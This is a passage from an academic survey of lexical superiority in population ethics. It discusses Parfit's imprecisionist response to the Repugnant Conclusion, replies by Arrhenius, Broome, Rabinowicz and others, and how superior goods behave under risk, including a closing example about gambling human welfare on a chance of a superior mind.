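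For example, suppose that the Century of Ecstasy is worth 100 to the person who lives it, and that no number of drab days is worth more than 50 to any one person. Within a life, the Century is strongly superior to a drab day. But if we rank populations by total welfare, three people with very long drab lives have nearly 150 between them, which outweighs one person's Century. So someone can agree with Parfit about their own future and still have no defence against the Repugnant Conclusion.

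The reverse combination is also possible. Someone might think that enough trivial pleasure makes a life better for the person living it than any high-quality life, but that a life with high-quality pleasures adds more value to a population than any number of trivial lives. This fits the impersonal reading of perfectionism.

Jensen uses the same distinction to separate Griffin's proposal from the Lexical View in *Reasons and Persons*. As Jensen understands the Lexical View, welfare lies on an ordinary scale, and superiority enters only when we add up lives, because the welfare of people with Blissful lives is given a weight that always dominates. A defender of the view then has to explain why other people's welfare should count for so much less. Griffin avoids this question because he locates the superiority in welfare itself. On his view, everyone's welfare counts equally, but no number of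 drab lives contains as much welfare as a sufficient number of excellent ones.

Mill could mean that a higher pleasure is *more pleasure* than any quantity of a lower one, or only that it is more valuable. He can still say that the more pleasure there is, the better, on the first reading but not on the second. If he meant the second, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it surprising that he thought his view compatible with the principle of utility. Roger Crisp suggested to them that Mill may have thought a pleasure's quality contributes to how pleasant it is, which would remove the conflict.

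Superiority within a life and superiority between populations are logically separate, but Nebel gives a reason to look for a single explanation of both. He starts from a comparison J. M. E. McTaggart made in 1927 between a million-year life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure and the life of an oyster-like creature that is barely conscious and has slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart thought the oyster-like life would be better if it were long enough, and he correctly predicted that many people would find this repugnant. But hardly anyone minds the idea that enough very short oyster-like lives would be better than a smaller number of very long ones, even though, as in the Repugnant Conclusion, the number of lives makes up for there being less welfare in each. This suggests that people object to the Repugnant Conclusion because the richer goods disappear, and those goods are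 just as absent from one very long oyster-like life.

### Parfit's version

In 2016 Parfit chose the weaker relation, defining "lexically better" to require only some *sufficient number* of the better things. When he applied this to populations, he compared drab lives with the existence of *many* people whose quality of life is high. He did not claim that one such life would be enough. Cato notes that someone can think a large population of wonderful lives is better than any number of poor ones without thinking the same of a single wonderful life.

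Parfit also rejected the ceiling model. He thought it could not be true of terrible lives, since another life of misery is no less bad when more people are already miserable. He also saw no plausible way to give good lives a ceiling but not bad ones. Nebel objects to the model for good lives too. If a creature never gets bored and remembers nothing, the second half of its life should add as much value as the first. And if extra lives had diminishing value, the value of bringing someone into existence here could depend on how many people live on distant planets, which seems irrelevant.

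Parfit held that drab lives keep their full value however many there are. He admitted that this makes no sense if the goodness of a population is a position on a scale or a single real number, because the combined value of the drab lives would have to rise without limit without ever reaching the value of the excellent lives. He concluded that we should not describe lexical views with scales or numbers. Ordered pairs offer another answer, because the second component can grow forever without changing the first.

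However, pairs do not give Parfit the *weak* superiority he wanted. In Nebel's simple ordering, one life with any important goods is better than any number of lives with none. This is hard to avoid. If an extra life has the same value whatever other lives exist, it is natural to accept Independence, and Jensen proved that weak superiority then implies strong superiority.

Parfit could reply that the proof relies on completeness, which he denied. He thought that two very different things may be only imprecisely comparable, so that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Without completeness, one can consistently accept Independence and hold that two excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, but that one excellent life is neither better nor worse than a million drab ones.

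But this reply helps Parfit less than it seems to, because if he accepts Independence, no number of drab lives can be *better* than one excellent life. If a million drab lives were better than one excellent life, then by Independence two million would be better than two excellent lives, and so on for any number of excellent lives, which would contradict even weak superiority. Still, one excellent life may not be better than every number of drab lives.

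## The objection from gradual series, and Parfit's appeal to imprecision

One of Parfit's doubts about perfectionism in 1986 was that the range from Mozart to muzak is fairly smooth. We can get from one to the other through a series of kinds of music, each nearly as good as the one before. If no amount of muzak can match a hundred evenings of Mozart, it seems that the series must contain a sharp break, where no amount of one kind of music could match a certain amount of the kind just before it, though the two hardly differ in quality. Parfit tried to answer this objection in his 2016 paper.

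### Why there has to be a break

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if "at least as good as" is complete and transitive, then in any finite series whose first member is weakly superior to its last, at least one member is weakly superior to the next. The proof does not need Independence.

Suppose a hundred evenings of Mozart are better than any amount of muzak, and Haydn is one step below Mozart. If a hundred evenings of Mozart are also better than any amount of Haydn, the break comes at this first step. If they are not, then by completeness some amount of Haydn, say 150 evenings, is at least as good as the hundred evenings of Mozart. By transitivity, those 150 evenings are better than any amount of muzak, so Haydn is weakly superior to muzak. We can then repeat the argument with Haydn and the next composer down. Either the break comes at one of these steps, or the last kind of music before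 muzak is weakly superior to muzak, and the break comes there.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz see two ways to respond. The first is to deny that anything in such a series is superior to anything else in it. Small losses then never add up to a radical one, and Mozart no longer seems superior to muzak once we consider what lies between them. The second is to accept the break but stop treating superiority as a radical difference in value. An evening of one composer might be only marginally better than an evening of the next, even though enough evenings of the better composer outrank any number of evenings of the other. They suggest that the first response may be right for pleasures that differ only in intensity, while the second may suit theories of welfare that include perfectionist goods.

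Parfit could not easily accept the break. He thought extra lives keep their full value, so by Jensen's proof, weak superiority between neighbours would imply strong superiority if the ranking is complete. A *single* life somewhere in the series would then be better than any number of lives almost exactly as good.

### Imprecise equality

Parfit instead denied that the ranking is complete. He agreed that some comparisons are precise. For example, a pain that lasts twice as long as another of the same intensity may be exactly twice as bad. But five minutes of ecstasy could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement, because no scale measures the relative importance of intensity and length.

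Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Parfit asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. A scientist can be compared with a composer, since Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists. But it is hard to believe that Einstein and Bach were exactly equal. He thought it most plausible that they were *imprecisely* equal.

Parfit calls two things imprecisely equally good if neither is better than the other, but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. For example, being a fairly successful writer might not be worse for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor might not be worse than being a slightly more successful writer. But being a fairly successful writer is worse than being a slightly more successful one. So "not worse than" is not transitive when comparisons are imprecise.

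Parfit thought the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts, and he did not attribute it to vague words. He suggested that people resist this idea because they picture value as a position on a line. On a line, if one thing starts out better than another and slowly deteriorates until it is worse, the two must at some point be exactly equal. Parfit thought there need be no such point when the things are of very different kinds.

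This blocks the proof about Mozart and Haydn. The proof moves from "a hundred evenings of Mozart are not better than 150 evenings of Haydn" to "150 evenings of Haydn are at least as good". If the two are only imprecisely equal, that inference fails.

Parfit called the resulting position the Imprecisionist Lexical View. It replaces the single break with zones in which things are imprecisely equally good. At the edges of each zone, it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another or imprecisely equal to it. Suppose that a world at level 100 is imprecisely equal to much larger worlds at levels down to about 80, and better than any world at a level below about 60. Between 80 and 60 there may be no fact about which relation holds. Neighbouring worlds are never far enough apart for one to be lexically better, but the ends of the series are. (Parfit illustrated this with imagined human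 beings who stop developing at earlier and earlier ages.)

### The Continuum Argument

Parfit applied this view to three arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. The simplest, the Continuum Argument, starts with world A, where many people have a very high quality of life. World B has many more people, all slightly worse off, and world C has many more again, slightly worse off still. The argument's premise is that a large enough gain in numbers makes up for each slight loss of quality. B is then better than A, C is better than B, and so on down to Z, where lives are barely worth living.

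Parfit rejected this premise at every step. He claimed that the larger of two neighbouring worlds is at best imprecisely equal to the smaller one. Since imprecise equality is not transitive, Z can still be worse than A.

A drawback of Parfit's view is that it gives very little weight to the number of people who live good lives. Suppose that the best things in everyone's lives become very slightly worse, and a trillion times as many people get to live these nearly perfect lives. On his view, the larger world is still not better. Parfit found this easier to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion, and he held that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. He also suspected that the premise he rejected appeals to us only because we consider each step alone, much as a single act of pollution can seem harmless when we ignore all the others.

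Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that the argument is invalid, so no premise needs to be rejected. As Parfit first stated it, the premise is only that for every population, *some* larger and slightly worse-off population is better. But the losses could keep shrinking. If the quality of life falls from 100 to 99, then to 98.5, then to 98.25, with each drop half the size of the last, it never falls as low as 98. Every step could be an improvement without the series ever coming near Z. The levels at which some number of people would be better than A may have a lower limit far above the level of a life barely worth living. Broome points out that such a limit is compatible with a sharp and complete ranking.

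This is right about the premise as first stated, but Parfit also paraphrased it as the claim that *any* slight loss of quality could be outweighed. If "slight" means at most one level, 99 steps lead from level 100 to level 1, and the argument is valid. Broome replies that this stronger claim is false if there is a limit, since one of the steps must cross it. He doubts that anyone's intuitions can reliably distinguish "for every population there is a small enough loss" from "there is a small loss that works for every population".

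He also questions whether most people find even the weaker premise attractive. Economists who assess a road-safety project count the lives it saves but never count the children the survivors later have. Broome thinks this is because they regard adding people to the world as neutral. If that is correct, no increase in numbers can make up for any loss of quality.

### The Up Down Argument

The other two arguments do not assume that extra people make the world better. They compare the following worlds, where *N* is some large number of people.

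| Argument | World | *N* people | A million times *N* other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up Down | A | level 100 | do not exist |
| | Alpha | level 200 | level 1 |
| | Y | level 2 | level 2 |
| Combined | A | level 100 | do not exist |
| | Raised A Plus | level 101 | level 95 |
| | B | level 99 | level 99 |

Parfit's version of the Up Down Argument involves much bigger changes at the top than Venkatesh's. Alpha seems better than A because *N* people have far better lives and all the others have lives worth living. Y seems better than Alpha because the same number of people have almost twice as much total welfare and share it equally. If both claims are true, Y is better than A.

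Parfit accepted that Alpha is better than A. The inequality in Alpha may be bad in itself, but he thought the much higher quality of life at the top outweighed it. Lives at level 2 contain no art or science, no deep love or friendship, no achievements such as bringing up children well, and no morally good people. He judged this loss great enough to make Y worse than Alpha, so he did not need to appeal to imprecision here.

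Rejecting this premise means accepting that a loss to very few people can outweigh a gain to very many. For each person who falls from 200 to 2, a million people rise from 1 to 2. The million gain a million units of welfare between them, and the one loses 198. Parfit therefore has to rely on the impersonal value of the best things. (He left open whether we should nevertheless choose Y over Alpha, since the better outcome and the right act might come apart.)

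### The combined argument

The third argument reaches the conclusion of each step in the Continuum Argument by raising, adding and redistributing, as the Up Down Argument does. Premise (H) is that Raised A Plus is better than A. *N* people are better off in it, and everyone else has a life that is not much worse. Premise (I) is that B is better than Raised A Plus, because the same number of people have more welfare in total and share it equally. It follows that B is better than A. Repeating the argument at each lower level leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. (Near the end of his paper, Parfit accidentally swaps the labels (H) and (I).)

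Parfit thought nobody could defensibly reject (H), so he rejected (I). B is better than Raised A Plus in total welfare and equality, but worse in quality, since the best lives fall from 101 to 99. He suggested that the two worlds are only imprecisely equal because these values conflict.

Parfit admitted that this claim is not plausible in itself. Unlike a fall from 200 to 2, which removes everything that makes life excellent, a fall from 101 to 99 removes almost nothing, and for every person who loses those two units, a million people gain four each. He asked readers to accept the claim anyway, because accepting both (H) and (I) leads to a conclusion he found much harder to believe.

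Arrhenius replies in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that even if Parfit's claim is less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, some other way of avoiding that conclusion might be less implausible still. Arrhenius also doubts that any values conflict in this case. In the move to B, the best things get slightly worse for *N* people and better for a million times as many, so people have more of the best things both in total and on average. A perfectionist can find a conflict only by giving special weight to the highest quality that anyone's life reaches. The two worlds might also contain the same best things, and differ in welfare only because people share pains more equally in B.

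According to Arrhenius, Parfit had earlier suggested that worlds are imprecisely comparable because they contain different numbers of people. That suggestion could not have helped him here, because Raised A Plus and B contain the same number. Arrhenius criticised it and urged him to appeal to conflicts of value instead, which Parfit did shortly before the 2016 paper appeared.

The combined argument is also harder for Broome to avoid than the Continuum Argument. Each round lowers the quality of life by a full level, so the steps cannot shrink towards a limit. Suppose the limit for world A lies between levels 60 and 59. At that step, Broome too must deny either that the unequal world is better than the one before it, or that the equal world with more welfare is better than the unequal one. In his paper, Broome considers only populations in which everyone is equally well off, and leaves such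 arguments aside.

### How far the imprecision has to reach

Parfit escapes the theorem about neighbours by denying its assumption that the ranking is complete. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove a weaker theorem that assumes only transitivity. They call one thing *minimally superior* to another if there is some amount of it that no amount of the other is better than. If the first member of a series is minimally superior to the last, some member is minimally superior to its neighbour.

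Suppose that no member of a series is minimally superior to the next. Then for any amount of Mozart, some amount of Haydn is better, for that amount of Haydn some amount of the next composer is better, and so on down to muzak. Since "better than" is transitive, enough muzak is better than any given amount of Mozart. Anyone who denies this conclusion must accept that, at some step, some amount of the better music is *not worse* than any amount of the slightly worse music.

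Parfit's view requires that imprecise equality between certain neighbouring worlds survive any increase in numbers. If B is not better than A when it has a million times as many people, it must not become better with a trillion times as many, or with any larger number. Arrhenius finds this hard to accept because, even if one person's slight loss and another's equal gain are only imprecisely comparable, enough gains of that size should make the outcome better.

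He presses the point by dividing the move from Raised A Plus to B into small steps. In each step, one person at the top falls slightly and a large group at the bottom rises by at least as much, so that they all end at the same level. According to a principle he calls Non-Elitism, this is an improvement if the group is large enough. If so, repeating the step for everyone at the top leads to an equal world like B through a series of improvements. To reject Non-Elitism, Parfit would have to hold that one person's slight loss can prevent an improvement, however many badly off people gain.

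Rabinowicz (2022) agrees, in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, that the imprecision has to be "persistent" in this way and that such persistence is highly unusual. But he thinks it is possible if imprecision means that there is more than one reasonable way to weigh the values involved. Some people might reasonably give quality so much weight that no increase in numbers makes up for a given loss of quality, and others might reasonably disagree.

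Hájek and Rabinowicz use the same idea to explain why the Continuum Argument is tempting. If most reasonable weightings favour the larger world and a few do not, the larger world is *almost better*. Each world in a series from A to Z can therefore be better or almost better than the one before, even though Z is worse than A. People accept the argument because they easily mistake "almost better" for "better".

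This is more informative than Parfit's bare claim that the worlds are imprecisely equal, but it does not obviously deal with the combined argument. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, argue that Hájek and Rabinowicz would probably have to reject the step from A to Raised A Plus, on the ground that one may reasonably care a great deal about inequality. They then show where that leads. The following numbers illustrate their case:

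- In the small world, ten people are at level 10.
- In the unequal world, ten people are at level 12 and ten at level 20.
- In the equal world, twenty people are at level 11.

The equal world is surely at least as good as the small one, since everyone is better off, the extra lives are good and there is no inequality. Suppose the unequal world is only almost better than the small one. Then the unequal world cannot be better than the equal one, because by transitivity it would also be better than the small one. But the two larger worlds contain the same number of people, and everyone in the unequal world is better off than anyone in the equal one. Denying that the unequal world is better than the equal one therefore violates the Pareto principle, on which an outcome is better if it is better for everyone. Parfit avoids this violation because he accepts the step to Raised A Plus, but he has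 to reject Non-Elitism.

### Fanciullo's one-minute lives

In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, the philosopher James Fanciullo grants Parfit's account of imprecision but argues that it leaves another way to reach a repugnant result. On that account, imprecision arises when things differ in quality, but a life can also be barely worth living because it is very short. Fanciullo imagines people who each live for a single minute of the kind of ecstasy found in A, with the accompanying memories. A series can run from A to this world by shortening lives and adding people, without changing the quality of any moment.

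Fanciullo argues that the comparisons in such a series are precise. A total of twenty-five seconds of pain is better than a total of thirty seconds of the same pain by a factor of exactly 1.2, however many people share it, if we set aside fairness and treat people as mere vessels for the pain. Likewise, a world with more ecstatic minutes in total is better, so enough one-minute lives are better than A. Parfit had considered a similar world, whose people live only as long as some flowers bloom. He thought it significantly less repugnant to rank this world above A, because some of the best things in life would still exist there.

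Fanciullo's other objection builds on this one. He adds a hundred drab years to each one-minute life and spreads the minute of ecstasy across them. The added years are worth living and take nothing away, so the new world seems better than the world of one-minute lives, and therefore than A. Yet its inhabitants have lives of muzak and potatoes, apart from sixty scattered seconds of ecstasy. Fanciullo thinks Parfit cannot reply that the two worlds differ in quality and so are only imprecisely comparable, because imprecision requires a trade-off, and here one good is simply added to another. For example, a banker who takes on some mildly rewarding writing has a better job than before, even though writing and banking are very different.

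Both objections assume that a life lasting only a minute can contain the best things in life. That may be true of ecstasy, but it is doubtful for most of the goods on Parfit's list. Nobody can bring up a child or write a symphony in a minute, and a person who comes into existence remembering having done so has not done it. If shortening lives destroys achievements and friendships, it does lower the quality of those lives, and Parfit can again appeal to imprecision. The objections are stronger against someone who counts excellent experiences as the best things. Parfit held this view at least in part, and he had already found it hard to accept a version of Z in which each person has one of the best experiences.

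### Vagueness instead of imprecision

One can also keep a complete ranking, accept that there is a break, and hold that "better" is too vague for the break to have an exact location. Parfit dismissed the puzzle of the heap as irrelevant to his series, but Broome reports that Teru Thomas has restated the argument in the form of that puzzle. A level of welfare is "super" if some number of people at that level would be better than A. Level 99 seems to be super and level 1 does not. It also seems that if any level is super, the level just below it is too. These claims cannot all be true, just as it cannot be true that a million grains make a heap, that one grain does not, and that removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap. Thomas concludes that "super" is vague, and therefore that "better than" is too.

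On this account, looking for the exact point at which quality begins to outrank numbers is like looking for the grain whose removal ends the heap. Every step looks safe because no step is clearly the one that fails. The account also does not add a new relation to "better", "worse" and "equally good". Qizilbash develops a related view by adding vagueness to Griffin's idea that enough of one good outranks any amount of another. He argues that Parfit appears to count incommensurability twice, once in saying that excellent lives are lexically better than drab ones and again in saying that neighbouring worlds are imprecisely equal.

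Broome objects that a puzzle of this form does not prove vagueness. In a row of coins, each heavier than the next by too little for any scale to detect, it seems that if one coin is above the average weight, so is its neighbour. Yet "above the average weight" is sharp, and the row contains an exact cut-off that nobody can find. Broome thinks the limit on the levels that could be better than A may be just as sharp.

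The example shows that we cannot infer vagueness from the puzzle alone. But the weights of the coins determine where the average falls, and it is much less clear what could make level 60 high enough but not level 59.99. Vagueness makes the break easier to believe in because nothing has to determine its exact position. It does not make the break smaller, because if value is also non-diminishing and Independence holds, one life just above the line outranks any number of lives just below it, wherever we draw the line.

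### Whether every loss is slight

All the arguments from gradual series share the premise that a finite number of slight losses can turn an excellent life into a drab one. Arrhenius calls this premise Finite Fine-grainedness and thinks it hard to deny. One can repeatedly shorten a life by a minute or two, or add some minor pain.

One way to deny it draws on the ordered pairs that Nebel uses to represent welfare. If important goods come in whole units, then any series that ends with a drab life must include a step at which the last unit disappears. That step may look slight, as when a friendship fades a little more and stops being a friendship, but on this view it is a great loss, so the supposedly gradual series contains a large drop. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel goes on to defend a more moderate lexical-threshold view, which also allows for incommensurability and is meant to avoid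 the most extreme consequences of the simple ordering.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson think that attempts to deny Finite Fine-grainedness fail, because a life can also become worse through a change in risk. Someone who is certain to have a deep friendship can face a one-in-a-million chance of losing it, then a two-in-a-million chance, and so on until the loss is certain. Each change in probability can be as small as we like, even if the friendship is all-or-nothing. A defender of superiority who maintains that the series contains a large drop would have to say that an extra one-in-a-million risk to a friendship can be a great loss.

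## Superior goods when outcomes are uncertain

Someone who thinks that losing a friendship is a great loss still has to decide how much a one-in-a-million risk of losing it matters. The definitions of superiority do not settle this, because they compare outcomes as if a person could pick one. In practice, people choose between gambles, meaning actions that might lead to any of several outcomes. For example, a person can pay for a composer's training but can't guarantee that it will lead to a great symphony.

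### Comparing chances of a superior good

The philosopher Roger Crisp gives an example much like McTaggart's. A soul in heaven must choose between the life of the composer Haydn, who dies at seventy-seven, and an oyster's life of mild pleasure that can last as long as the soul likes. Thornley points out in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that we should not explain the superiority of Haydn's life by giving it infinite value. A 1% chance of infinite value is also worth an infinite amount, so the soul would have no reason to prefer the certainty of Haydn's life to a gamble with a 1% chance of Haydn's life and a 99% chance of the oyster's.

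Ordered pairs, which list higher goods first and lesser goods second, avoid this problem. To evaluate a gamble, we multiply each possible pair by its probability and add the results. If Haydn's life is (100, 0) and the oyster's is (0, 50), a gamble with a 1% chance of Haydn's life and a 99% chance of the oyster's is worth (1, 49.5). Haydn's life for certain is better than this gamble, as it should be. But the gamble is also better than an oyster's life of any length, because its first number is 1 and the oyster's is always 0. This would be true even if the chance of Haydn's life were one in a billion.

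Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, applies this reasoning to Parfit's perfectionism. A donor can give money either to poverty relief or to an art school that might discover a great artist. To set aside Parfit's doubts about great suffering, Huemer assumes that the poor people have lives barely worth living but are not suffering greatly. Suppose the relief would give a million people ten units of lesser goods each, which comes to (0, 10 million). The art school offers a one-in-a-million chance of a masterpiece. If a masterpiece counts as one unit of higher goods, the expected pair is (0.000001, 0), so the art school is the better choice. It would remain the better choice even if the relief reached a trillion people.

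Lesser goods now matter only when two actions offer exactly the same expected amount of higher goods, which almost never happens. Poverty relief would still be better than the art school if there were a two-in-a-million chance that one of the children it helped would become a great painter, but only because of the painting.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls a decision theory fanatical, roughly, when low-probability outcomes dominate the decisions it requires. Ordinary expected-value reasoning can be fanatical too, but it lets a one-in-a-million chance outweigh a sure benefit only if the prize is more than a million times as large. With ordered pairs, any chance of a single masterpiece, however small, outweighs a sure benefit in lesser goods.

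Lexical superiority has similar effects when one loss is worse than any number of lesser losses. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith considers someone who could drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache. If a death is worse than any number of headaches, and the drive carries even a one-in-ten-million risk of a fatal accident, the driver should stay at home, however many headaches the painkillers would cure.

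Thornley turns this feature into a general objection. Arrhenius's theorems are meant to show that no ranking of populations can satisfy a few compelling conditions. They don't apply to ordered pairs, because they rely on Finite Fine-grainedness, the premise about slight losses. Like Arrhenius and Stefánsson, Thornley replaces slight losses with slight increases in risk, and then proves new versions of the theorems. These require, roughly, that a large enough gain in welfare elsewhere can make up for a slightly higher risk to one person. That is hard to deny, but it is false on the expected pairs if the risk is to higher goods and the gain is in lesser ones.

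### Ignoring small probabilities

Most people would reply that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to matter. A perfectionist could hold that a chance of a masterpiece outranks all lesser goods only above some threshold probability.

Huemer objects with a story about a donor who has $20,000 and meets two struggling artists, each of whom needs $10,000 to go on working. Suppose the threshold probability of producing a masterpiece is 1 per cent, and each artist would have a 0.9 per cent chance with that support. Considered on its own, each gift would do less good than giving the money to the poor. But if the artists' chances are independent, the two gifts together have a 1.79 per cent chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so making both is better than any amount of poverty relief. The donor should therefore make both gifts, even though each is a mistake whether or not she makes the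 other.

The result is worse with larger numbers. A foundation that considered a thousand such artists one at a time would reject them all, although supporting them all would have given it about a 99.99 per cent chance of at least one masterpiece. By following the threshold, it gives up a near-certain masterpiece, which it believes to be better than all the relief it provides.

One could instead apply the threshold to a whole series of gifts. But then a donor who has already supported one of the two artists should support the other, while a neighbour with the same money who has supported neither should give it to the poor. If we also count other people's gifts, enough gifts with a small chance of success will together pass any threshold, and society as a whole should again put art before everything else.

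Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes. In Smith's example, a pile of ten million pills contains one poisoned pill, and the rest are painkillers. If we may ignore any risk below one in five million, we may give a friend a pill from the pile. If ten pills are poisoned, the risk of death is one in a million, so we may not. But if we treat each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of only one in ten million, and we may ignore all ten. Grouping equally bad outcomes together does not solve this. If the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people and so on, the outcomes are not equally bad, so we may still ignore them all, even though more lives are at stake. And if we also treat each harmless pill as a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the threshold, which leaves nothing to evaluate.

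In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) defends lexical priorities using tools from decision theory. According to Smith, he proposes ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable relative to the most likely one. This rule always leaves something to evaluate, but Smith argues that dividing outcomes more finely can still change the verdict.

Smith suggests that we may ignore outcomes that are *abnormal*, meaning that they would call for a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would call for one, but picking a poisoned pill at random from the pile would not, however finely we divide the outcomes. The proposal is therefore more stable than a probability threshold, but it still requires us to count many long shots. Suppose a donor draws one of ten million envelopes at random, and one of them contains a plan sure to produce a masterpiece.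 Drawing that envelope needs no more explanation than drawing any other, so we may not ignore the chance of drawing it, and that chance outranks any sure amount of lesser goods.

### Superiority between outcomes but not between gambles

A ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine how to rank gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should surely prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the others would turn out better. So a perfectionist might hold that a masterpiece is better than any amount of poverty relief,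 but that enough relief is better than any mere chance of a masterpiece.

Huemer thinks this defeats the purpose of believing in superiority, since no action is ever certain to produce or preserve a masterpiece. His conclusion seems hasty, because the amount of relief needed to match a chance of a masterpiece could rise without limit as that chance approaches certainty. For example, relief for a million people might match a 50 per cent chance, relief for 99 million a 99 per cent chance, and relief for about a trillion a 99.9999 per cent chance. So superiority could still make a large difference when a masterpiece was very likely.

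Superiority is hard to keep out of gambles entirely, though. If a masterpiece is better than relief for any number of people, then a chance of a masterpiece is presumably better than the same chance of that relief. It also seems at least as good to have a one-in-a-million chance of relief for ten trillion people as certain relief for ten million. If so, a one-in-a-million chance of a masterpiece must be better than certain relief for ten million people. The argument works for any number of people and any probability above zero, and it does not rely on ordered pairs.

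The perfectionist could refuse to gamble with lesser goods in this way. But on the sliding scale above, helping two million people for certain is better than a 50 per cent chance of a masterpiece, which is better than a 50 per cent chance of helping a trillion people. So the perfectionist would have to help two million people rather than take an even chance of helping a trillion.

Beckstead and Thomas study the general form of this choice in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They call a theory *reckless* if it gives up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough gain, and *timid* if it lets someone pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They show that every theory with a transitive ranking is one or the other. Expected-value versions of utilitarianism are reckless about creating good lives, but timid theories also have implausible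 implications.

### Putting a ceiling on value

The ceiling model, in which each further unit of a good adds less than the one before, does much the same within ordinary decision theory. In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that moral absolutists can answer the objection from risk with orthodox expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of their values.

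Suppose the total value of poverty relief approaches 100 but never reaches it, and a masterpiece is worth 200. One masterpiece is better than any amount of relief. But a 10 per cent chance of one is worth 20 on average, so enough relief is better than that chance. This method doesn't require a separate threshold, and splitting an outcome into several doesn't change the average.

However, this limits only the value of the lesser good. If every masterpiece adds 200, a one-in-a-million chance of a million masterpieces is worth 200, which is more than any amount of relief. To rule out such gambles, we must limit the value of the higher good too. If all possible masterpieces together are worth less than 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of any number of them is worth less than 0.001.

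The resulting theory is timid. If a million masterpieces are worth 999 and any larger number is worth less than 1,000, having the million for certain is better than a 99.8 per cent chance of any larger number, because that chance is worth less than 998. Smith objects that ceilings also make some people's wellbeing count for less than others', since the millionth person to escape poverty adds less value than the first even if both gain equally.

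Nebel's objection about people on distant planets applies here too. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that the problem is more general. Given modest auxiliary assumptions, superiority is incompatible with the principle that we may ignore people whose welfare and existence are the same in both outcomes. (Ordered pairs satisfy that principle, so they must violate one of the auxiliary assumptions.)

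### From lexical duties to lexical goods

The debate about risk began with absolute duties. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) asked how a theory that absolutely forbids some kind of action should treat an action that might be of that kind. As Huemer describes their example, a skier is endangering several people's lives, and someone who could save them by killing the skier does not know whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Huemer extended the problem to goods, where thresholds cause a similar difficulty. Just as two permissible risks can combine into a forbidden one under a duty not to harm, two misguided gifts can combine into the best thing to do when there is a good to promote.

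Two replies that defenders of duties can give do not carry over to superior goods. One is to forbid only *intentional* harm to innocent people. Most actions involve no such intention, so an absolute ban need not rule out nearly everything. But whether a masterpiece comes into existence depends on what happens, whatever anyone intended. The other reply is to limit the risk each individual may face. This makes some sense for rights, which belong to particular people, but nobody in particular has a right to the next masterpiece.

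Huemer thinks both replies fail even for duties. The first leaves open how sure we must be that a person is not innocent before we may harm him intentionally. Under the second, if the limit is 10 per cent, a soldier may not shoot a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, but he may have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, if that would end the war and save many more lives.

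If we give full weight to every small probability, an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid almost everything, because any action might break a forgotten promise. A superior good does not cause this paralysis, since some action usually offers the largest expected amount of it. The problem is that we must always choose that action, however much of the lesser goods we lose.

Huemer would avoid all these problems by giving every reason a finite weight, so that a chance *p* of something with weight *W* has weight *p* × *W*. Defenders of duties can accept this without losing much, because a very weighty duty would still give way only in extreme cases. But Parfit cannot, because giving the best things a finite weight, however large, does not block the Repugnant Conclusion.

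### A small chance of a superior excellence

Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of creating a mind whose excellence outranks any amount of ordinary human good, setting aside whether any excellence could do so. The project would also certainly deprive ten billion people of most of the comfort and pleasure in their lives. Judged by the expected pairs, the project is worth it. A larger loss or a smaller chance would not change this.

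This assumes that people lose only lesser goods. Suppose each person also loses one unit of friendship, knowledge and art, and that these goods rank equally with the new mind's excellence. The project then destroys ten billion units of higher goods for certain, so a one-in-a-million chance of success is worth taking only if success would produce more than ten quadrillion units. But if the mind's excellence is also superior to the best human things, it needs its own component, ranked ahead of the other two, and the gamble is again worth taking.

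Even then, the project must offer a better chance of such excellence than leaving people alone. If people had a two-in-a-million chance of creating the same mind later without the sacrifice, and the project would prevent this, leaving them alone would have the better expected pair.

Under weak superiority, the gamble must offer enough of the superior good. If it takes a thousand such minds to outrank every amount of ordinary good, the gamble must offer a chance of creating a thousand, not just one. Any such chance is enough, however small, for anyone who accepts the claims about gambles that extended superiority to every probability. Given Independence and a complete ranking, Jensen's proof shows that a single mind is enough. If some comparisons are imprecise, as Parfit thought, a gamble on one such mind might be neither better nor worse than leaving people alone.

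A threshold of 1 per cent rules out a single attempt. But 20,000 independent attempts have about a 2 per cent chance of at least one success, so the threshold does not rule out the whole series. If ordinary good is capped at 100 and excellence at 1,000, a gamble that sacrifices nearly all ordinary good would need at least about a 10 per cent chance of achieving excellence. If superiority holds only between outcomes that are certain, a large enough loss of ordinary good outweighs any chance of excellence short of certainty.

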